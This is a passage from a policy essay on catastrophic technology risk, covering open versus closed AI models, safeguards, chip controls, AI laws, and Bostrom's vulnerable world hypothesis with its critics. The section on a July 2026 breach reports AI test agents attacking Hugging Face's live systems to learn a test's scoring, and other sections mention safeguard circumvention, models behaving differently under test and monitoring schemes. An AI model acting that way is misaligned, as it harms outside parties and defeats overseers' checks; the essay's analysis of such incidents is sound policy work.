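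According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. A company can hold back a risky model without its rivals' agreement, but if each company judges the risk for itself, the unilateralist's curse implies that the most optimistic one will release first.

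Rival companies that agree to slow down might also be agreeing to keep out newcomers. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer regulator, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition. That is one reason to have a public authority set the terms of any slowdown.

### How quickly open models catch up

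A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and fix faults. It gives up this control if it releases an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download. Users can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the company can't recall copies they have downloaded.

Open models are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed models by about four months. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that two open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

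Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months can obscure large differences in what they can do. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One task was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, whereas the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed about half the time.

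Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the closed models, but an open model can now carry out a simulated attack on a weakly defended network from start to finish. Its safeguards did not prevent the attempt. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so a customer might have got much less from those models with the same request.

Governments can restrict access to a closed model, as the United States did a month earlier. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Somebody had reportedly found a way round their safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used one returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards. No government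 could withdraw an open model this way once thousands of people had copied it.

### How much harm a safeguard can prevent

Suppose that a closed model gains a dangerous ability today and that a comparable open model will have it L months later. A perfect safeguard on the closed model then delays misuse by L months. The delay is worth most if defenders use it. If they start work today and halve the remaining danger every T months, the safeguard prevents this share of the total harm that misuse would otherwise have done:

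1 − 2^(−L/T).

| Time defenders need to halve the danger | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60% | 80% | over 99% |
| 1 year | 21% | 33% | 75% |
| 5 years | 5% | 8% | 24% |

A well-run organisation can often repair a software flaw within weeks, so even a short delay helps a great deal against cyberattacks. Anthropic allowed time for such repairs in April 2026 by first releasing Mythos only to a few trusted organisations, because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Hospitals and small firms with old computers take much longer to repair flaws. Preparing a country for a new disease takes years, so a safeguard that lasts four months prevents very little of the total harm from a biological weapon, and it only postpones the harm if the danger never falls.

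The percentages are upper limits for the assumed lag, because attackers will get past some safeguards before any open model arrives. But frontier models keep improving, so a company that keeps its safeguards in place can always hold back the newest abilities for a few months, even as older ones spread.

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a country gains little by giving up safety rules for a lead in AI that will soon vanish. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The fast spread of AI makes it harder for one careful company to protect the public, but if Abiri is right, it also makes racing less valuable. However, if AI systems become able to improve themselves quickly, as some people expect, a lead of a few months could matter enormously.

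Governments could try to lengthen the lag. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which makes chips the closest thing in AI to fissile material. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China account for about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier systems. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) shows that these controls have been uneven. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. It did not issue a rule until November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad.

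Controls on chips also limit training much more than use, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A finished model can then be copied at almost no cost, whereas every new nuclear bomb needs more uranium or plutonium.

### The case for open models

Anyone can study an open model's internals and test it as they like without the developer's permission, and they can publish faults that the developer would rather not discuss. With a closed model, outside researchers depend on the access the developer gives them, and the developer can change the model before anyone repeats a test.

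Open models also help people defend themselves. A hospital or a small country can run one on its own computers, where no foreign government can switch it off. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and the French president said that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend open models as one of several kinds of insurance.

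Attackers and defenders can use many of the same skills. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before attackers who knew of the flaw could exploit it. This example shows that AI can help defenders, but not that defenders need open models, since Google built and runs the agent itself.

Another argument for open release is that if a few companies and two governments control the strongest systems, they can decide who may use them and on what terms. Even opponents of open release see a danger in such concentrated power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for an institute that wants the ability to halt frontier AI worldwide, rates the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as high if the United States runs a single national project to dominate AI.

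Barnett and Scher nevertheless think that releasing highly capable models would drastically increase the danger from malicious actors. They doubt that better defences can make up for this, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. This objection is persuasive only for models that give real help with such weapons, and many don't. Since nobody can take back a published model, it makes sense to find out before release whether it gives such help.

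In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, and the policy failed because the knowledge spread through publications and free software. Supporters of open models can fairly cite this as a warning that controls on software rarely last. But as the table shows, even a control that lasts only a couple of years may be useful if defenders act quickly.

### Whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory

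Much of the argument about open models depends on whether AI can supply the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked. Hong and colleagues published the most direct test so far in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. During the summer of 2025, the participants did laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

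Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the main set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to show that AI hindered people. Those with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. On one of these, growing cells, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, though even this difference could be due to chance.

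The trial is good evidence that AI did not turn most beginners into competent virologists that summer. Many people had expected more, because the same models did very well on written questions about laboratory work. But there were only nine successes in all, and a rough calculation shows that the results are consistent with AI doubling the success rate, from 6.6 per cent to about 13. Aum also had trained scientists, who might have made better use of the advice than these novices did.

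The trial used AI models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. No comparable trial of the 2026 models seems to have appeared. Until one does, a company that publishes a new model cannot cite this result as proof that the model is safe.

### A breach by a leading developer's own agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was sealed off. The models broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined the attack. It judged that the attack was mainly a way to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

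Much of the press described the models as having gone rogue, a description Woodward and Rogoyski reject because it shifts attention from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. The models were pursuing the task they had been given, and nobody had reliably enforced its limits. That is a fair account of who is responsible, but a system that will attack an outside company to do better on a test is dangerous even if a person set the test.

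Other developers have reported incidents like OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency, and in August Meta said that its AI had hacked another company. Nobody is known to have been physically hurt. All three companies rank in the top four of the July index.

The incidents make it hard to divide developers into a responsible majority and an irresponsible few. A company can publish a detailed safety framework, campaign for stricter laws and still make a mistake that lets its models attack strangers. Many failures at nuclear plants and chemical factories also came from respectable companies that believed their safeguards were working. The incidents don't show that the AI companies involved are worse than other developers, because they run more tests on stronger models and have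 disclosed failures that a more secretive company might have hidden.

OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its model training for two weeks. So a leading company can pause briefly on its own, despite what it says about competition, at least after a public embarrassment.

The breach also happened inside a test, before any public release. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators focus too much on release terms and too little on how companies use and contain their models. California's law is a partial exception because it requires large developers to summarize for the state the risks they find in their internal use of models.

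### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now develops xAI's models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

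The accord addresses the right problem, since its monitoring is meant partly to keep models from hacking other systems. But it has no formal means of enforcement, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Each company hires its own auditor, and models may behave differently when they are tested. Peer control worked in nuclear energy because a regulator had the power to close a plant, and the accord has no comparable regulator.

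At a meeting on 3 December, the companies and the government set the first deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has met its commitments, but the public will learn little unless somebody publishes the results.

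Of the nine companies in the July index, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai are outside the accord. None of them is American, and all four publish open models. Even if every signatory complied fully, a malicious user could still try these four companies' models.

### Binding laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted binding rules. The table compares three of the laws with the accord.

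| | Whom it covers | Main duties | Penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | Internal controls, outside auditor, board review | None | First deadlines on 31 December |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Any company offering such a model in the EU | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025, fines became possible a year later |
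| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with the main duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

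California's law lets courts enforce voluntary frameworks, because a large developer that breaks its published framework can be fined. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and it is trivial for the largest developers.

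The European rules go further, since they require companies to reduce serious risks, not only to describe how they might. They also cover sufficiently powerful open models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed an official code of practice that explains how to comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the law still binds both companies.

None of these laws has been in force long enough to show whether it prevents accidents or misuse. Their most useful result in the next few years may be incident reports. AI developers could repeat one another's mistakes if they keep their failures to themselves. The operators at Three Mile Island repeated a mistake already made at another plant.

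### Whether Congress will override the states

Technology companies have asked for a single national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting duties are especially costly for small firms. His complaint is reasonable for AI laws in general, but less so for laws that apply only to a few very large developers.

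The industry's attempts to override state AI laws have mostly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports the privacy group EPIC's view that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to set state laws aside. Pressure may still have had some effect. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

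The FRONTIER Act, the main bill in the House of Representatives, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. When two members introduced it in July 2026, it would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November one of them, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

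A national minimum of this kind suits a problem in which the least careful developer matters most. It would raise the standard for companies that now do little and let states go further if Congress set it too low. A fixed national rule would be simpler but could soon be out of date. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to override state laws for three years because "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

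Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, which improves the chances of a stricter bill. Trump has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation and could veto such a bill. Even a strong American law would do little to restrain a foreign company that does no business in the United States and publishes its models for anyone to download.

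## Surveillance and global governance as a general answer

Most rules for dangerous technologies stop at a border or cover only some of the people who could do harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what it would take to close all such gaps, including those around technologies not yet invented. He concluded that governments would have to watch people closely enough to stop almost any act of mass destruction before it happened, and that the world would need an authority able to make governments cooperate.

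Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck.

### Easy nukes

In Bostrom's thought experiment, a nuclear bomb needs no scarce fissile material, and anyone can set one off by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, realises this and wants to keep it secret. To persuade his colleagues not to publish, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret.

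Suppose that the American government then bans nuclear physics. The physicists who lose their jobs wonder what the danger is, and some of them work it out, as do scientists in other countries. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after the first cities burn, governments confiscate glass and batteries, search homes and execute people on the spot for possessing banned materials. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb.

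Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

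The semi-anarchic condition has three features. Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely. Many act from self-interest, and a few, called the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

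Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. He sets aside most of the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance because he considers them already well known. He therefore gives one reason for creating these powers, and its strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is. He leaves open whether the reasons against them are stronger.

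### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who does the damage | Why they do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb | A few individuals or small groups | Hatred, delusion, extortion, or curiosity about what will happen |
| Type-2a | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first survives | A few powerful states | Fear of being attacked, or hope of gain |
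| Type-2b | "Worse global warming": the climate reacts far more strongly to emissions | A great many people, each doing slight damage | Money, comfort and convenience |
| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment destroys the planet | Scientists taking ordinary care | They expect the benefits to outweigh the risk |

Only Type-1 vulnerabilities depend on people with unusual motives. In the "safe first strike" scenario, submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so each side knows the other could destroy it without warning. The danger comes from this incentive to attack first, which might move even an ordinary government that wanted only to survive. If only one in a million of the actors able to launch such a strike would choose to do so, it would not be very alarming for a handful of states to have the power.

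A Type-2b vulnerability needs even less malice. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half of humanity. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, this would prevent disaster only if the saving lay between those two figures.

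In a Type-0 case, everyone might mean well and cooperate fully but still be wrong about the physics. Scientists correctly calculated before the first nuclear test in 1945 that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons for the Castle Bravo test in 1954, and it reached 15 because they had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing.

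A weapon that does more harm per use can create a Type-1 vulnerability even if it is harder to make. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five moderately skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions in a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years. Aum Shinrikyo had more people than that and had been trying for about five years when police raided it.

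### Why halving the apocalyptic residual might help so little

Bostrom claims that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He explains why but omits the arithmetic, which is short.

Let N be the number of people who would use a new weapon to cause mass destruction, and K the number it would take to devastate civilization. Devastation follows if N is at least K. Nobody knows K in advance, because a future weapon might let one person kill anywhere from one million people to all eight billion. That range spans about four powers of ten, and Bostrom treats each as roughly equally likely. So suppose K is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000.

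Halving N prevents devastation only if K lies between N/2 and N. Measured in powers of ten, the distance between those two numbers is

log₁₀ N − log₁₀ (N/2) = log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30.

If 10,000 people were willing to use the weapon, reducing them to 5,000 would help only if K, the number of users needed to devastate civilization, were between 5,000 and 10,000. The chance of that is 0.30 divided by 4, or about 7.5 per cent. To halve the risk, society would have to reduce the 10,000 to 100.

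The effect of halving the number of willing people depends on the range of K. About 1,200 people who each killed a million would be enough to reach Bostrom's threshold, so K may span only three powers of ten, in which case halving would cut the risk by 10 per cent. If K spanned six powers, the cut would be 5 per cent. The effect also depends on the starting number. If only 100 people were willing and K spanned four powers of ten, the risk would start at 50 per cent, and halving their number would lower it to 42.5 per cent. This is the same drop of 7.5 percentage points, but it removes 15 per cent of the risk.

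In Sotos's model of civilizations that biotechnology can destroy, halving each person's yearly probability of attacking almost halves the yearly risk. Bostrom's result differs because he assumes that plenty of people would attack and asks how many it would take, whereas Sotos assumes that one attack is enough and asks whether anybody will attack this year. If one attacker is enough, halving the expected number from 0.02 a year to 0.01 cuts the yearly chance of an attack from about 2 per cent to 1. Halving it from eight to four cuts the chance only from 99.97 per cent to 98.2.

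Reducing the number of dangerous people therefore helps most while few people have the means to do harm, a point Bostrom also makes. At first, only specialists in certain laboratories might be able to use a new biological technique, and screening applicants to those laboratories more closely could greatly reduce the risk for several years. Once anyone could easily use the technique, this screening would no longer help.

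### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom finds that the familiar remedies would all leave gaps in a world of easy nukes. Censorship delays a discovery until someone else makes it, and controls on materials are useless if every household has them. Punishment can't deter people who accept their own ruin. Stopping all research might protect civilization, but he thinks it is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe in itself. That leaves preventive policing, by which he means the ability to intercept anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction.

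Bostrom illustrates it with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit continuously. Software interprets the wearer's hand movements and identifies nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and other monitors watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how a government could misuse such a system.

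Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 a person each year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He does not estimate what such a system would cost today. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

Whether the surveillance system could work depends on how long an attack takes to prepare and whether the preparations look different from innocent activity. In the world of easy nukes, someone carrying a battery and a pane of glass might be planning to build a nuclear weapon or repair a greenhouse.

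Bostrom considers building the surveillance system before a black ball appears and leaving most of it switched off. He argues that the system would take years to build, whereas a dangerous discovery might spread within hours.

### Why policing within each country would not be enough

If one release of a germ could kill billions, preventing it would be a weakest-link problem, because any country that failed to police its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom says it would be unacceptable for even one state to refuse the necessary controls, including a state that refused out of respect for its citizens' constitutional right to privacy.

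Domestic surveillance also doesn't stop one government from attacking another, and it may make war worse by helping governments control their own people. For Type-2a cases, Bostrom wants an authority that could order every state to give up a weapon and inspect each state for compliance. The authority might keep some nuclear weapons itself in case a state cheated. It would need power only over disputes that could devastate civilization. Bostrom says a single dominant superpower could, in theory, fill this role.

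He doubts that states would cooperate in time without such an authority. During the Cold War, both sides knew that nuclear war could destroy them, and disarming would have saved over $10 trillion, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. He acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol is a better precedent for cooperation, but no country depended on ozone-destroying chemicals to defend itself.

### Whether individuals are becoming more dangerous

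The economist Robin Hanson answered an early version of the paper in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Hanson had yet to see anyone show data over time to support the claim, made by many people in technology, that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg had compared the lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in how much harm small actors could do.

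Some recent attacks support Hanson's view. In 2003 a man set fire to a subway train in Daegu, South Korea, with a container of flammable liquid. The fire killed 192 people, about nine times as many as Aum Shinrikyo killed with sarin after years of work by trained scientists.

The best reply is that past attacks are weak evidence about a weapon nobody has discovered. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that dangerous new weapons usually come from better understanding, which helps people know where to search. He imagines a planet whose sand is magnesium and whose air is carbon dioxide. Its inhabitants have never seen fire and have no reason to fear it. Once their chemists learn to make oxygen and a strong spark, anyone could start a blaze that burned everything in its path. Nielsen has only roughly checked the chemistry, but the example shows how a danger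 could be absent from every record until people understood enough to create it.

In the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok tries to estimate the risk that any one invention is a black ball, given that humanity has not yet drawn one. He supposes that people have made a billion inventions and discoveries so far. If each had carried a risk of 7 in 10 billion, the chance of drawing no black ball would have been about even, so the risk per invention was probably no higher than that. But he also calculates that at the present rate of growth, people might make three billion inventions a year by 2200. At the same risk per invention, civilization would have only a 12 per cent chance of getting through that year.

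The calculation assumes that every invention is equally risky, and Tabarrok warns against treating it as a forecast. It does show that a long safe history doesn't rule out a dangerous future. Even so, Hanson's objection is a good reason not to make large sacrifices now, since nobody has shown that easy mass destruction is close. He also worries that governments respond especially badly to extreme scenarios, and that reasoning from unlikely disasters produces bad policy.

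### False alarms and missed plotters

Even a very accurate surveillance system would mostly flag innocent people. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any threat. Suppose that exactly one in a million, or 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, is plotting mass destruction. Suppose also that over a year the system detects 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand.

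The surveillance system would catch 7,920 plotters and flag about eight million innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand would be guilty. If the error rate of one in a thousand applied daily instead of yearly, the system would raise about eight million false alarms every day.

Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To stay within that ratio in this example, the system could flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000 each year. At that rate, governments would still imprison about 800,000 innocent people.

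The best answer is that an alarm need not lead to prison. An officer could question the suspect first, or the authorities could bar the suspect from buying certain equipment. A second check that cleared 99% of innocent suspects would reduce their number from eight million to 80,000 if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. The mistakes might well be related, because a hobbyist whose chemistry looks like bomb-making to one examiner may look the same to the next.

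Governments could also watch fewer people, as Bostrom suggests in a milder version of the Panopticon. If they monitored only a million laboratory workers, one of whom was a plotter, the same error rate would produce about a thousand false alarms. The ratio of innocent to guilty among those flagged would be no better, but inspectors could make a thousand visits, and most people would keep their privacy.

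Missed plotters are a harder problem. The system in the example would miss 80 of the 8,000. If each could destroy a city, 80 cities would be lost, and if any one of them could kill everybody, the surveillance would have achieved nothing. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000, the system could miss no more than about one plotter in 800,000. Setting the software to flag people on weaker evidence would catch more plotters but also raise the number of false alarms.

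### Surveillance and tyranny

Bostrom himself lists several ways surveillance could do harm. A dictator could use it to crush a rebellion, and a majority could use it to stamp out unpopular beliefs. People who know that everything they say is recorded may stop saying anything provocative. According to *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), a European Parliament committee documented many instances of even democratic governments using spyware against their own citizens.

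Leaving the system switched off would not remove this danger. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that the police could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rule for years, but the cameras would still be there when someone came to power who ignored it. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism".

He suggests reducing the risk by requiring several independent bodies to approve each use, and by showing officials only the information they need. He also argues that building a careful system in calm times might prevent a harsher one from being built in a panic. Nielsen goes further and asks whether engineers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would protect liberty while detecting catastrophic threats. He is surprised at how little harm Apple, Google and the American intelligence services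 seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. Since most surveillance has had little outside oversight, he thinks it could be improved a lot.

That is a reasonable research programme, but Nielsen has no design yet. Requiring several approvals, like the two keys for launching a missile, can stop a rogue officer, but it is much weaker against a ruler who can replace the people who must approve.

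Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that surveillance might enlarge the apocalyptic residual, the people it is meant to stop. He objects to treating this group as fixed. Oppression can leave people so bitter that they come to hate humanity, so a creeping police state could create more of them, which would then seem to justify still more policing. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

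Surveillance may plausibly create enemies, but a novel can't show how many. People can also become enemies without it, as Aum's leaders did when they turned to mass murder in a democracy. Even if surveillance created many enemies, it could still reduce the danger. If it made would-be attackers ten times as numerous but stopped 99 per cent of their attacks, successful attacks would fall by 90 per cent. The danger would be greater if some of the new enemies worked inside the monitoring system, because they would know how to avoid it.

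Ćirković would rather reduce the residual by limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalising people who have already turned against humanity. The halving calculation suggests that this would do little against a weapon anyone could use. He answers that some attacks probably need a minimum number of people working together, and that even a partial reduction would buy time.

### A world state as a danger in itself

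Tabarrok thinks that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. In many of the deadliest events in history, governments killed or starved their own people, and a world government could do so on a larger scale. It would have to stay in power to do its job, which would give it reasons to crush dissent and hold back any new industry that might produce rivals. It would also want the most dangerous weapons for itself.

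He also doubts that such a government would use its power well. States already have full authority over pollution within their borders, yet few tax carbon nationally and many subsidise fossil fuels, because a well-organised industry gains a lot from a subsidy while each taxpayer loses only a little. A world government would face the same pressures. If a faction took it over, dissidents would have no other country to flee to, and there would be no rival system to show that people could live better.

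There is a similar debate about the term "existential security". Sears (2020) proposed in *Existential security* that security policy should protect humankind as a whole, because protecting each nation separately could make threats to humanity worse. Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in the subtitle of their own *Existential security* whether this would mean safeguarding humanity or globalising power. Ćirković thinks that they partly misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures would increase the potential for tyranny only in proportion to the threat. This is a fair defence of Bostrom's paper, but it is less reassuring about governments, because they would decide for themselves how large the threat was.

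One commenter on Tabarrok's essay notes that Bostrom calls continuous surveillance in every country necessary only if a single malicious use of some technology could kill billions, and does not say that a small suspicion of such a danger would justify it. Tabarrok in turn accepts that moderate international oversight of specific technologies, as with nuclear weapons, could reduce risk without creating a world state.

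A simple comparison shows what the two sides would have to settle. Let v be the probability that a Type-1 black ball appears this century, r the share of that danger that surveillance would prevent, and t the probability that it would lead to a lasting global tyranny. If devastation and tyranny were equally bad, building the system would reduce the total risk only if

v × r > t.

With v at 10 per cent and r at 80 per cent, t would have to be below 8 per cent. Nobody has good estimates of any of these numbers. A permanent tyranny might also be worse than a disaster that survivors could recover from, in which case t would have to be lower still.

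The comparison also leaves out the harm surveillance would do even if no tyrant ever took over. If one person in a million is a plotter, a million others must wear a camera for each plotter caught. A permit or a background check burdens people when they do a particular kind of work, but they would have to wear a freedom tag during every conversation. Daniel Ellsberg could not have copied the Pentagon Papers in secret while wearing one. Bostrom wants the system to suppress only acts that nearly everyone condemns, but the cameras would record everything else as well, and a later government could use them to suppress other acts.

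Bostrom replies that even people who deeply distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if it were necessary to keep whole regions from being destroyed. He is probably right, but governments would have to impose the surveillance before anyone knew whether it was necessary, since he argues for building it early on the assumption that there would be little warning. Barnett and Scher, who take the danger from AI very seriously, still list as open research questions how to avoid authoritarianism and how little intervention in other countries would be enough to keep the world stable.

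### Developing protective technology first

Bostrom also supports a much less drastic policy, which he calls differential technological development. Governments, funders and scientists would slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because it could make bomb material easier to produce. He would also put more money into detecting outbreaks and filtering air.

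The policy can help even if every possible invention will come eventually, because the order in which inventions arrive affects the risk. If a dangerous technology arrives ten years before the defence against it, and the chance of catastrophe in the meantime is 2 per cent a year, the total risk is about 18 per cent. Delaying the technology by two years and bringing the defence forward by three would cut the gap to five years and the risk to about 10 per cent. Bostrom rejects the argument, often made by scientists, that if they don't do a piece of work, somebody else will. He says that if their work made no difference to the timing, it would be a waste of money.

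Tabarrok prefers to speed up everything. He suggests that almost every dangerous technology has an antidote, such as a better vaccine against a new germ. If all research went twice as fast, the ten-year gap would shrink to five without any government having to decide which inventions were dangerous. But some defences also require hospitals to train staff and factories to produce vaccines, and this work may not go twice as fast just because research does. The huge number of useful inventions also doesn't show that any of them will counter a particular weapon. Bostrom accepts that attack might keep its advantage over defence however far technology advances.

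Tabarrok's warning about enforcement is more persuasive. If a treaty banned laser enrichment, companies that wanted it for nuclear power would obey, while a government that wanted bombs might keep developing it. The ban would then hold back the peaceful use more than the military one. Tabarrok thinks it is safer for governments to fund protective work than to ban dangerous work, since they will often misjudge which is which.

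Protective work needs public money or some other incentive because, as Nielsen points out, much of safety is a public good, and markets supply too little of it. He mentions taxing technologies in proportion to the harm they do to others as one remedy. Such a tax suits pollution better than a rare catastrophe, whose harm nobody can measure in advance.

Ćirković wants researchers to map the space of possible technologies to see which lines of research lead towards a black ball. He compares them to a car mechanic, who can find the likely cause of a breakdown without knowing every part in detail. The map would help funders choose what to slow down. But it would also help an attacker, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself reveal dangerous information. Like Szilard in the thought experiment, the people making the map could not warn others away from a discovery without telling them something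 about it.

### Suleyman's containment

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a middle course in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. He uses "containment" to mean the ability to control, limit and if necessary shut down a technology at any stage of its development or use, which is broader than restricting it to a few supervised actors. He admits that powerful technologies have nearly always spread, and treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception.

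Suleyman fears both the catastrophes that uncontrolled technology could cause and the surveillance state that people might accept to prevent them. He describes a narrow path between the two and proposes many partial measures for staying on it, including more safety research, outside audits, licences, treaties, and the use of chokepoints such as advanced computer chips to gain time. No single measure has to stop everyone, because another may stop an attacker who gets past the first.

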